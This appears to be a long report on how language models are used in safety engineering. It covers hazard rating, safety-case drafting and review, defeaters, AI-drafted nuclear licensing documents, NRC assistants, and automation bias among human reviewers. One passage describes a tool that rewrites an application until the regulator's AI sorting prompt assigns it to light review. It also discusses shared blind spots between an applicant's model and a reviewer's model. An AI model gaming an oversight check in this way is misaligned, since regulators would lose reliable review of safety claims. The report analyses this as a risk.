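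FMEA multiplies three scores to get a risk priority number, so small differences in the scores can change the result substantially. A failure with scores of 9, 3 and 4 gets 108. If another run of the model raises each score by one, the number becomes 200. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) lists inconsistent scores among the main limitations of language models and calls for people to validate the results.

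Wu and colleagues collected 3,000 records from industrial projects for SAFARI, the largest test of ratings. The records all concern unintended drive force, but they vary in road, weather, speed and people nearby. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 records they had set aside. They gave each model three solved examples and ran it both with and without an instruction to write out its reasoning first.

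The models nearly always identified who was at risk, but they did badly at choosing the ASIL. GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 score, 0.261 out of 1, and chose the right ASIL in 41.5% of cases. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms for each level and then averages the levels equally, so a model cannot score well just by recognising the most common one.

Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple rule that used no AI. For instance, it gave the highest severity to any case involving a pedestrian or cyclist, and otherwise based severity on the difference in speed. The rule scored 0.171, beating five of the 18 combinations of model and instruction.

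When the models wrote out their reasoning, they wrongly assigned QM to 41.0% of the cases that the engineers had placed at ASIL A, B or C, compared with 14.9% when they did not. For ASIL C, the highest level in the data, the proportion rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A carmaker that accepted those QM ratings would have left serious hazards without any special safety requirements.

Overall accuracy can hide this problem. A Qwen model that wrote out its reasoning had the highest accuracy, at 53.3%, but a lower macro-F1 than GPT-5.5. QM is a common label in these records, so a model that chooses it more often can get more cases right while missing more of the dangerous ones.

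SAFARI may be somewhat unfair to the models. They scored at most 0.200 out of 1 for describing the hazardous event, which is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' view that models are generally good at this. Missing information may be one reason. In one example, Wu and colleagues fault the model for leaving out context, but the engineers' description mentions a downhill road and the scenario printed beside it does not mention a slope. An engineer who had seen only three examples might also struggle to match how a company usually rates controllability.

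The data also cover just one malfunction, and developers have released stronger models since. Even so, a crude rule did better than several of these models, so unfamiliar company habits are unlikely to explain all the errors. Until somebody shows better results on comparable records, engineers should rate the risk themselves before seeing a model's rating.

### Drafting a safety case

Language models can write safety cases that look right. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) summarises earlier work in which GPT-4 had moderate success at writing them but lacked knowledge of the field. It also cites a 2025 comparison by Odu and others, who judged model-written cases relatively good but not sufficient to certify critical systems without people.

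AI can also do the more limited task of translating an existing claim into a formal notation that a program can check for contradictions. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, tested Google's Gemini Pro on 285 claims from real safety cases. About 35% of the translations were direct and another 52% kept the meaning with small differences, but about 13% changed or lost it. In one case, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities".

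Bloomfield looked for errors by having the model translate the formal version back into English. This exposed most of the large losses but could not catch every mistake, because a model that wrongly turns "performed" into "adequate" may faithfully translate "adequate" back. The claim that an assessment was adequate is much stronger than the claim that somebody performed it.

Bloomfield's larger concern is that engineers may miss out on what they learn by writing the case. British nuclear regulators treat a safety case partly as a demonstration that the operator understands the plant. Some of the writing is only clerical work, such as keeping hundreds of cross-references consistent, and few people would mind losing it. But engineers also discover gaps in their understanding when they try to explain why a system is safe. A company that gets a finished draft from a model may not discover those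 gaps. Trials in nuclear licensing have begun to show how such drafting works in practice.

### Looking for counter-arguments

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. A defeater would be that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. Engineers use fault trees and FMEA to find ways the system can fail, but they look for defeaters to find weaknesses in the argument, such as unreliable evidence or a false assumption.

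Raising doubts about a safety argument is one of the more promising uses of AI, because a false doubt is usually less harmful than false reassurance. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who asks a model whether a car's automatic brakes are safe at night. The model's answer is that they are, because of the infrared sensors, but the car has no infrared sensors. If the model had instead generated a question about whether the sensors work in the dark, the engineer would have lost only a little time to the mistaken premise.

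Viger and colleagues had a model generate 171 defeaters for two safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. About 52% included concrete details of what was wrong, where and why. About 5% were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair.

The researchers also had eight practitioners use the tool while developing safety cases. The practitioners added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases. People and the model each found some defeaters that the other missed, which supports using the model as an additional check. The practitioners found the tool especially useful after making a first pass themselves.

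A 32% adoption rate is respectable for suggestions that take seconds to read, but it shows only that engineers thought those doubts were worth recording. It doesn't show that any of them led to a real defect, or that the list included the most important doubt. Bloomfield had ChatGPT and Gemini look for defeaters in a project report and compared the results. The lists covered the general type of problem he considered most important, but not the particular problem.

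He also warns that long lists can overwhelm reviewers and replace their own thinking. Viger's argument that false doubts lead only to excess caution therefore doesn't always hold, because an engineer who has to dismiss 200 weak doubts may also dismiss a valid one.

### Reviewing a finished case

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, asked models to review entire safety and security cases. They gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) four published cases, including the safety case for an infusion pump that patients use to give themselves painkillers. The models judged whether each argument was understandable, correctly structured, sufficiently expressed and open to attack. The researchers used three kinds of instructions and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews.

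One of the researchers then scored the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful they were. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 2.92 with a simple request and 1.95 with step-by-step instructions and a worked example. Reviews were usually more informative than useful. Even with the example, DeepSeek-R1 scored only 3 for usefulness when it attacked an argument, the part of a review that most needs judgement.

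The infusion pump case contained a real flaw. It gave no evidence for its claim that the designers had dealt with the danger of overinfusion. DeepSeek-R1 flagged this and suggested adding test results. Gemini flagged it too, but also wrongly flagged the claim about underinfusion, which did have evidence. The two claims had the same label by mistake, which apparently caused Gemini's error.

None of the models consistently found all such duplicate labels, though they usually found at least half. An ordinary script could find every one in less than a second. Companies should therefore use conventional software for checks with exact rules and save language models for checks that require reading.

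The models also disagreed about which cases were good. Yu and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and got results from −0.16 to 0.15. The models were all from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably write better reviews. A more basic limitation is that nobody had a full list of the flaws in the four cases, so the scores reflect how good the reviews seemed to a knowledgeable reader, not what share of the flaws the models found.

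### The NASA critique

Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who work on safety-critical avionics at NASA's Langley Research Center, looked for scientific evidence that language models are fit to write or assess safety arguments. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), they report finding 14 works on the subject, of which only eight described any study of how well the models performed. They concluded that none had shown the models to be fit for either use.

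Some researchers tested models on the notation of safety cases, such as which elements a diagram may contain. Graydon and Lehman point out that the answers are in manuals on the internet. Correct answers about notation also do not show that a model can judge whether an aircraft is safe.

In six studies, researchers tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. One group reported that a model completely identified more than half the defeaters for an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But the examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models might have been repeating text from that data. The examples were also small, academic ones that left out much of what aviation standards require.

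Graydon and Lehman also question the goal of having a model write safety cases, which supporters justify by saying that people make mistakes and that safety cases are expensive. People would still have to supervise the model, which is a different job from writing the case, and researchers do not know how well people do it. Graydon and Lehman also doubt that automating the typing would save much money, because the expensive part is the thinking.

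They therefore want experiments on the whole process, including the people. They list 14 questions, such as whether engineers would still notice evidence against their own argument, whether they would still look for more evidence when they need it, and what certification would cost in total. They also want comparisons with cheaper alternatives. If a model is useful because it has learned common defeaters, a printed checklist of them might help just as much.

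### Does the critique still hold?

Later work answers some of these objections. SAFARI uses thousands of previously unpublished industry records, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Its simple rule is also the kind of low-effort alternative that Graydon and Lehman asked for, and several of the models compared poorly with it. However, Wu and colleagues have now released the data, so future models may train on it, and later scores will be harder to trust.

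Viger's trial with practitioners is a small step towards testing people and models together. It is reasonable evidence that engineers find some of the suggestions useful, but not evidence that the finished safety cases were better. Experiments on how people review AI drafts are starting to provide some of that missing evidence.

The critique mostly holds for writing and reviewing whole safety cases. Yu and colleagues' four cases had 24 to 76 elements each, but they note that an air traffic control safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. All four of their cases were published examples, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

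Gangopadhyay and colleagues have designed a study that would meet more of Graydon and Lehman's demands. They propose a system for medical-device manufacturers that links each suggested hazard to its sources, its assumptions, any warnings about weak support and a record of the reviewer's decision. They would test it on unpublished or newly built cases, compare it with simpler uses of AI, and measure the number of hazards found, unsupported claims and experts' reviewing time. They have not yet published results.

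How a model was trained does not determine how often it is right, so one part of Graydon and Lehman's critique was weaker from the start. They argue that language models produce "bullshit" by design, because they repeat patterns instead of applying principles. They use the word as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it, to mean talk produced without regard for the truth. Their argument is a good reason to check models' work, but models now write programs with proofs that a checker accepts. Models' performance on safety arguments has to be measured, as Graydon and Lehman themselves say.

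### Why a score is hard to give

Hazard analysis has no equivalent of a proof checker, which can verify whether a proof is correct. Researchers usually compare a model's list of hazards with one made by experts, who may also have missed some.

It is possible to estimate how much is missing with a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, tag them, release them and see how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. Bloomfield tried this with the two models' lists of defeaters. If the first list has n₁ entries, the second has n₂, and m appear on both, the estimated total is

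N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one model finds 30 defeaters, another finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The second model found a third of the defeaters on the first model's list, so it presumably found a third of all defeaters. If its 20 are a third of the total, there are 60. The two models found 40 of them, which would leave 20 that neither found.

From his own lists of about 40 defeaters, Bloomfield estimated a total of about 70. He is right to call the exercise speculative. The formula assumes that every defeater is equally easy to find, but the most dangerous one may be the hardest. It also assumes that the two searches are independent, but models trained on similar text tend to find the same obvious defeaters, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

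Even deciding whether two entries match can be difficult. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' program reported total disagreement between models because the models had used different names for the same controllers. Matching entries by shared words helped but still missed many paraphrases.

The severity of a hazard also depends on the setting. If an infusion pump is slow to warn that its tube is blocked, the patient gets too little medicine. This may be a nuisance or an emergency, depending on the drug, the patient and whether the nurses rely on that alarm. Neither a model nor an expert can determine the severity from the pump's design documents alone.

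Experts also disagree with each other. Rohlinger and colleagues examined how two reviewers had rated Viger's defeaters on a scale from 0 to 2. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The reviewers agreed on 42 of the 75 explanations (56%) of why each doubt about the cruise control mattered. Both gave mostly high ratings, so the agreement expected by chance was 57% and kappa was −0.02. The highest kappa for any part of the defeaters was 0.44, which is moderate agreement.

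Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to rate defeaters, using the cases on which the reviewers had agreed. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, and its ratings were more consistent with individual reviewers' ratings than the reviewers' ratings were with each other. Such a program could help to sort a long list of defeaters. But because it was trained on cases where the reviewers agreed, it cannot be used to determine which expert is right when two disagree about whether a doubt matters.

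Testing models on flaws planted in unpublished designs, or on accidents that happened after their training ended, would get around some of these problems.

### What the evidence supports

The table starts with the tasks where the evidence most favours AI. These tend to be tasks where an engineer can check each answer against a document.

| Task | Evidence so far | How far it supports using AI |
|---|---|---|
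| Tracing requirements and linking related items | Raeisdanaei and colleagues report strong results for links within STPA | Good for suggestions, since engineers can check each link |
| Extracting places where equipment can fail | 99% right and 84% found, on 12 types of equipment | Good for a first list, but not a complete one |
| Suggesting hazards and loss scenarios | Mostly useful answers in small studies | Fairly good as an addition to the engineers' own search |
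| Raising doubts about a safety case | Eight practitioners adopted about 32% of suggestions | Fairly good as a second look |
| Translating claims into formal notation | About 87% of 285 claims kept their meaning | Mixed; people must compare each claim with the original |
| Finding what a change affects | Viger reports early success only on highly constrained updates | Weak |
| Reviewing a whole safety case | Coherent reviews, but no measure of the flaws missed | Weak |
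| Drafting a whole safety case | Small academic examples | Weak |
| Rating the risk of a hazard | Best macro-F1 of 0.261 on industrial car records | Evidence against relying on it |
| Showing that no serious hazard is missing | No complete list to test against | None |
| Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable | No agreed right answer, because it depends on values | None |

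## What happened when AI drafted nuclear safety documents?

Most experiments on AI-written safety cases have used small academic examples. In early 2026, two American trials used AI for a more realistic task: drafting parts of the safety documents for a nuclear reactor. Experts considered both drafts useful starting points, but both trials revealed problems. The draft from the first trial gave a leak limit nearly double the real one and described safety systems that the reactor did not have. In the second trial, the tool had trouble distinguishing a safety limit from an ordinary operating range.

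### The Idaho study

Idaho National Laboratory is the US government's main centre for research on nuclear power. It has converted an old reactor building into a test facility called DOME, for experimental reactors that produce up to 20 megawatts of heat. The Department of Energy (DOE) authorises these experiments itself but, like the NRC, requires a safety analysis first.

In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had AI write one chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for DOME, assuming the facility would host a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The chapter describes the plant and its site and summarises the safety case.

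They used an unfinished Microsoft product, the Generative AI for Permitting Solution Accelerator. It divides the work among several AI agents, which coordinate, look things up, write and review. The agents ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The model was already old, but the government's secure cloud service had not yet approved anything newer than the GPT-4 series.

The tool used retrieval-augmented generation, which means that it searched a library of documents before writing and gave the model the passages it found. The library included design descriptions of the building and the reactor, hazard evaluations and engineering calculations. The process has four steps:

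1. A program cuts every document into chunks, here normally 1,200 tokens or roughly 900 words long.
2. A second model, called an embedding model, turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar lists.
3. When the tool has to write a section, it turns the request into numbers in the same way and picks the chunks that match it best.
4. The language model receives those chunks along with the request, and writes the section.

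The search has to be selective because GPT-4o could take in only 128,000 tokens at once. At the normal settings, the search could pick four chunks from each of 20 documents, or 96,000 tokens. If it misses the page that gives a reactor's power, the model has to leave the number out or supply one from its training. The embedding model also could not read tables or images, where engineers put many of their numbers.

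### What the settings changed

The researchers varied five settings, one at a time, and compared the results for a section on the plant's major structures.

| Setting | Normal value | Lowest value tried | Highest value tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each chunk | 1,200 tokens | 300: dwelt on the reactor building and neglected the rest | 2,400: repeated the reactor building almost word for word |
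| Overlap between chunks | 180 tokens | 0: did not reliably reach the later structures | 360: repeated its opening near the end |
| Neighbouring chunks added to each match | 1 | 0: often generic descriptions | 2: smoother text, but with dimensions still "to be confirmed" |
| Most chunks from one document | 4 | 1: read like a standard template | 8: more detail on cooling, but blanks such as the facility's name |
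| Minimum relevance of a chunk | 80% | 20%: plausible features with no clear source | 100%: faithful to the sources, but left out the wind and snow loads |

The relevance threshold matters most for safety. When it was low, the tool padded the section with features that many nuclear plants have, such as a secondary control centre. The tool left out real design values when the threshold was very high, and an engineer is less likely to notice an omission than an invented feature.

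These impressions come from one section of one chapter. The same settings produce different text each time, and the researchers mention repeating only the test of neighbouring chunks, which they repeated three times. Some of the other differences may therefore be due to chance.

### Scores and errors

Sinha Roy and colleagues also gave the request for this section to two newer chatbots and scored all three answers from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

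| | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical meaning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Tracing facts to sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The worst factual error was in the leakage limit for the containment building, which is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. The design documents limit total leakage to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a set test pressure. Both chatbots reported this correctly, but the Microsoft tool wrote 10,500, a number that appears in none of the sources. If that number had gone into a test procedure, a building that leaked 9,000 would have passed, despite exceeding the design limit by over 60%.

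The researchers noted no factual errors in ChatGPT's answer, but it left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down automatically. Claude described this system in detail, and the researchers quote the passage as an example of good work. However, the passage may contain a discrepancy. It describes a vote among four channels, any two of which can shut the reactor down, but lists only three, A, B and C. The fourth may be somewhere else, or the preliminary design documents may disagree. Claude's answer scored 5 out of 5, although a safety reviewer would want to know which explanation is correct.

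Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the whole chapter from the Microsoft tool. They found that it:

- described boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which belong to other kinds of reactor;
- gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, 30 times the most that DOME can host;
- contained few numbers, and no tables or figures;
- repeated itself and went into detail where an overview was needed;
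- included leftover instructions, remarks in the first person and bits of conversation between the AI agents.

Some of these faults came from the setup. The team wrote its requests without the analysts' help, the feature for checking one section against another did not work, and a limit on the agents' exchanges cut them off mid-conversation. Some design values did not exist because the reactor was hypothetical. The gap between GPT-4o and the chatbots suggests that newer models would avoid many of the other faults.

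The stray instructions matter least, even though they look worst, because any reader will notice and delete them. A nuclear engineer would also spot the boric acid error. The wrong leak rate is more dangerous because 10,500 looks plausible, and a reviewer would have to check the design document to discover the mistake.

### Half the time?

The analysts estimated that starting from this draft would save about 50% of the time needed to write the document by hand. That is plausible, since even a flawed draft provides an outline and a lot of routine description. Sinha Roy and colleagues first report the saving as an estimate but later call it "demonstrated", which overstates the evidence because nobody timed the analysts while they corrected the draft.

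They also consider it an advantage of the tool that people who were not nuclear safety specialists produced the draft. This frees the specialists for other work, but it also means that they don't see the errors until the chapter is finished.

The team had planned a tougher test. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025), a plan with the same title as the study, proposed that independent experts compare an AI-written analysis with the one DOE had already approved for DOME. DOE staff would then conduct a mock review, and the case study would succeed if the document met the criteria for real submissions. The February study reports neither the expert comparison nor the mock review. The approved analysis follows an older template, so the researchers could not compare the two section by section.

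The plan projects savings of up to 50% in regulatory review as well as in writing, and DOE has since repeated this figure in publicity. The study provides no evidence about review time. The laboratory nevertheless intends to use AI next on documents for a real project, a test bed called LOTUS.

### 208 pages in a day

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a second trial with the same generic gas-cooled reactor. The company Everstar used its AI tool, Gordian, to convert a preliminary safety analysis written for DOE into part of a licence application to the NRC. Gordian produced 208 pages in a day. DOE says a team of people would normally need four to six weeks.

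Gordian also retrieves passages from source documents and cites them. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the tool drafted chapter 5 of an application, and experts had prepared detailed instructions for each step. The instructions specified which regulations applied and required the tool to cite its sources and check its own work.

The comparison with four to six weeks covers only producing the draft. DOE did not say how long the experts spent on the instructions or on checking the result. At ten minutes a page, checking 208 pages would take about 35 hours, so the saving could still be large. However, Gordian worked from safety analyses that people had already written. It reorganised their conclusions for a different regulator, which is easier than finding out whether a reactor is safe.

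One expert reviewed the document. A DOE spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert found it consistent with "a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version to be revised. DOE's announcement was more favourable, praising the document's "quality, rigor, and depth". DOE has not published a list or count of errors, so it is impossible to say whether Gordian's draft was more accurate than the Idaho one.

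Gordian's one clear advantage was that it reported when information in its sources was missing or inconsistent. The preliminary analysis had many gaps, and a list of them is much more useful to an engineer than made-up values.

### Limits and operating ranges

The DOE spokesperson also said Gordian needed to get better at distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. DOE left this out of its announcement, but it is the most important fault anyone has reported from the trial.

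The operating range is where operators keep a temperature or pressure on an ordinary day. The safety limit is the value it must not exceed even in an accident, so there has to be a gap between the two. Suppose that the gas leaving a reactor has a safety limit of 850 degrees and that operators normally keep it between 730 and 760. The thermometer can read 10 degrees too low. If a pump fails, the gas heats up by 60 degrees before the reactor shuts down. The highest reading at which the reactor can safely run is therefore

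850 − 60 − 10 = 780 degrees

The normal range stays 20 degrees below this. If an AI draft gave 850 degrees as the top of the operating range, operators following it might run the reactor at a reading of 840. The gas could actually be at 850 degrees, and if the pump then failed, it would reach 910, 60 degrees over the limit.

The opposite mistake costs money instead. If the draft gives 760 as the safety limit, a harmless rise to 765 would count as a violation, and the company might have to shut down the reactor and explain itself to the NRC.

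Checking the citation might not reveal either mistake, because the source document does contain the number 850, in the right units and about the right temperature. Gordian's rule of citing everything is a good defence against inventions such as the 10,500 leak rate, but to catch these mistakes the reviewer has to know what the number is for.

### The regulator's own assistant

The NRC launched SimplifAI, an AI assistant for its staff, in August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model and bases its answers on NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026).

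*Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* explains how the NRC uses an AI assistant when a company asks to run an existing reactor at higher power. Each review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 NRC branches, and the agency wants to finish it in under 12 months. Nakanishi, who wrote the paper and heads one of the NRC's licensing branches, describes two versions of the assistant, both with selected documents and ready-made prompts.

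Project managers use the first version to summarise an application, prepare for meetings and check that it includes the required parts. The second is for technical reviewers, who were still testing it on current applications. The reviewers want it to compare an application with earlier ones, check it against questions the NRC has asked in the past, extract the relevant parts of a plant's licence and supply templates for the evaluation.

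Nakanishi writes that the assistant "must always be an assistance tool", with a human in the loop. The NRC's official list of its AI uses, *How We Are Using AI*, similarly rules out AI as a substitute for professional judgement or legal interpretation.

The rule doesn't specify how much the person in the loop has to do. In one sample prompt, Nakanishi asks the assistant to sort the technical sections of an application into three bins, using the agency's guidance on which reviews need more depth. A person will still make the safety finding on every section, but will spend less time on a difficult one if the assistant puts it in the bin for light review and nobody objects. Nakanishi also asks for the reasons and criteria behind each choice, so a project manager can check the sorting before the review begins.

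### Has AI cut months from reviews?

In June 2026 Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said that AI was taking months off licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Reviews have become faster. The NRC's December 2025 web page *Licensing Efficiencies* compares planned and actual times for six reviews, all of which finished early. The safety review for TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor took 18 months instead of the planned 27.

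AI cannot explain most of this. The NRC finished reviewing Kairos Power's second Hermes reactor four months early and NuScale's newer design two months early, both before SimplifAI existed. SimplifAI was available for only the last few months of the Kemmerer review. The agency's explanations include reusing environmental information from earlier reviews and asking its advisory committee to concentrate on novel issues. It lists AI under current work, with a pilot on a uranium enrichment plant application and some help finding precedents.

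*Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025), by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports new reactors, also describes the NRC cutting review times through experiments and process improvements. SimplifAI was available for most of the Long Mott review, but the NRC's web page gives no actual review time because the review was still in progress.

Sall may still be right about reviews in 2026, particularly smaller ones. But in March, Sall had told FedScoop that most of the agency's AI uses were still pilots. To support Sall's claim, the NRC would need to publish the hours staff spent on similar reviews with and without AI.

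According to Wilkinson (2026), in *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, the agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, wants to judge AI by whether inspectors do less paperwork and reviewers find information faster, without harm to the quality or independence of decisions. Counting hours would therefore not be enough. Quality is harder to measure than time because a missed problem may not come to light for years. The NRC plans to publish a new AI strategy in the coming months, which would be a good place to explain how it will measure both.

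### Assistants in the plants

Plant operators have adopted AI more quickly. An October 2026 IEEE Spectrum article, excerpted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported that AI assistants had been offered that year at nearly all of the 94 American reactors and accepted at most of them. These assistants work with documents and report to people, and IEEE Spectrum stressed that they have no role in operating a plant.

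The most widely available tool is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, which the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched in August. Three industry organisations had chosen the company through a competition, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). NIVA answers questions using regulations, industry guidance and technical reports, and finds records of how other plants dealt with similar problems. Its search model was trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC data, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). Plants, including some of Constellation Energy's 21 reactors, tried NIVA for six months before the launch. A separate Atomic Canyon product, Neutron, searches a plant's own licence documents, procedures and maintenance history.

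Another company, Nuclearn, has more than 65 American partners. Its software helps them look up how a plant solved an earlier problem and file paperwork with the government. Southern Nuclear's employees have built their own assistants with Microsoft Copilot, and *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) reports thousands of documented uses.

AI is well suited to searching documents. If an engineer wants to know how other plants repaired a certain valve, the assistant can point to a report for the engineer to read. The Diablo Canyon plant in California installed Neutron in 2024, hoping to cut searches from hours to seconds, according to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM.

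An assistant with no access to the controls can still affect safety decisions. An engineer might ask which of the plant's calculations depend on a certain pump. If the assistant misses one, the company could wrongly conclude under 10 CFR 50.59 that it may replace the pump without the NRC's prior approval. Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, and a technician might apply its suggestions to the equipment within the hour.

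### The same model on both sides

If an applicant drafts with AI and the NRC reviews with AI, both could easily rely on the same model or the same documents. The NRC's assistant runs on an OpenAI model, as the Idaho tool did. NRC staff use Microsoft Copilot to compare documents, and staff at any plant can do the same. Atomic Canyon trained its search model on the NRC's archive, and SimplifAI also draws its answers from NRC documents. The human-in-the-loop rule doesn't prevent both sides from using the same model on the same application, though these examples don't show that this has happened.

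In one of the Idaho errors, GPT-4o gave a gas-cooled reactor a boric acid system. This is probably because nearly all commercial reactors use water as a coolant, so most of the nuclear documents that a model learns from describe water-cooled plants. A reviewer's model trained on similar documents might not flag the error, and might even flag a correct application for leaving the system out.

Shared documents can lead the applicant's and reviewer's tools to accept the same error, even if their models differ. Suppose an old NRC evaluation accepted a calculation that contained a mistake. The applicant's tool finds the evaluation and copies the method, and the reviewer's tool then finds the same evaluation and reports that the method has a precedent. Comparison with precedent is also least helpful for the new parts of a design, which have none.

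An applicant could also exploit the overlap deliberately. Nakanishi's public slides include the sorting prompt, so a company could reword a section until the model assigns it to light review. A tool that rewrites text until it passes an automated check will do this even if the company doesn't intend to deceive anyone. DOE already plans to add an AI reviewer that checks Gordian's drafts against NRC guidance before submission.

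The NRC could measure how much two models' mistakes overlap. For example, it could plant 200 errors in a set of documents and have both its own model and the applicant's check them. If each model missed 20 errors and their mistakes were unrelated, only about two of the missed errors would be the same (20 × 20 / 200). If 12 were the same, the NRC's model would have caught only eight of the 20 errors that the applicant's model missed. Its overall success rate of 90% would then be very misleading, because only errors that the applicant's model missed would reach it, and it would catch just 40% of those.

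The NRC has been testing models from both OpenAI and Google, so it could use a different model from the applicant's if applicants disclose which one they used. This would help only partly, because different companies train their models on much of the same text. For critical calculations, it is safer for the NRC's engineers to repeat the work with their own software, starting from the design data rather than the applicant's description.

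### Faster answers, fixed deadlines

*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) proposes connecting applicants and the NRC directly through AI agents, which would handle the routine questions and answers that take up much of a review. Formal requests from the NRC would remain separate. Dave, who manages a group working on intelligent systems at Argonne National Laboratory, examined more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor reviews with his team and found that 95% of the interactions raised no issue that blocked progress.

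Dave projects that a review could cost $28 million and take 15 months, compared with $500 million and seven years for NuScale's first design. Elsewhere in the same presentation, the projected savings are smaller, at 65% of the time and up to 77% of the labour. None of these savings has been shown in a real application. Much also depends on whether the agents could recognise the other 5% of interactions, since a question that looks routine may expose a serious problem.

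President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, explains much of the hurry. It required the NRC to set fixed deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months for deciding applications. The administration wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050, and the NRC will still be rewriting its rules well into 2027, according to Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*. Wilkinson (2026), in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, reported that lawmakers and others had raised concerns about this streamlining.

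Supporters argue that the deadlines make AI necessary. Trey Lauderdale, who runs Atomic Canyon, said in Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) that the NRC and the industry would need a lot of help to meet them. Lauderdale sells that help, but the reviews do take a lot of work. The NRC's review of NuScale's application took more than 250,000 staff hours and involved about two million pages, according to the Idaho team's plan. The agency now expects many more applications, and GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, calls on it to assess its staffing needs better. If the NRC has too few reviewers, it may have to rush any reviews it does without AI.

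Critics worry about who is asking for faster licensing. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, notes that AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms that will power their data centres. It warns that these conflicts of interest could weaken the firms' readiness and safety culture, and doubts the claims made for AI-written licensing documents. The conflict is real, because a company that needs electricity for AI may also sell the software that drafts the application, and the regulator may use that company's software too. FedScoop names the NRC as a collaborator in the Everstar trial, although DOE's list of partners omits it.

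Both camps say that experts will check the AI's work, so a lot depends on how much time those experts get. If AI halves the time that reviewers spend searching, the NRC could use the time saved to examine the unusual parts of a design more closely. A fixed deadline discourages this, because managers can count a month saved much more easily than a problem found. Applicants also benefit sooner than the agency does. A company can now generate 208 pages in a day, but an NRC engineer who wants to know whether 850 degrees is a limit or an operating range still has to check the analysis behind that figure.

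## Do people still catch errors when AI writes the first draft?

People catch some errors in a machine's work, but they miss more when the machine goes first and is usually right. Experiments with students, pilots and doctors have shown this since the 1990s. Evidence about engineers who review AI-written safety documents is scarce, so estimates of how well they catch errors rely on extrapolation from these other groups.

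Psychologists divide these mistakes into two kinds. A person makes an error of omission by overlooking a problem that the machine did not report, and an error of commission by following the machine's wrong advice. An engineer who approves an AI-written hazard analysis that has no entry for a broken sensor wire makes an error of omission. Accepting the Idaho tool's leak limit of 10,500 would have been an error of commission.

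### Students and pilots

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an early experiment in which eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events in the session, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

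Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map in front of them showed the right answer. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet the students underestimated the aid's reliability. They thought its announcements and its instructions were each about 82% reliable, when the true figure for both was 94%. Simply telling engineers that a language model makes mistakes may therefore do little to help them catch those mistakes.

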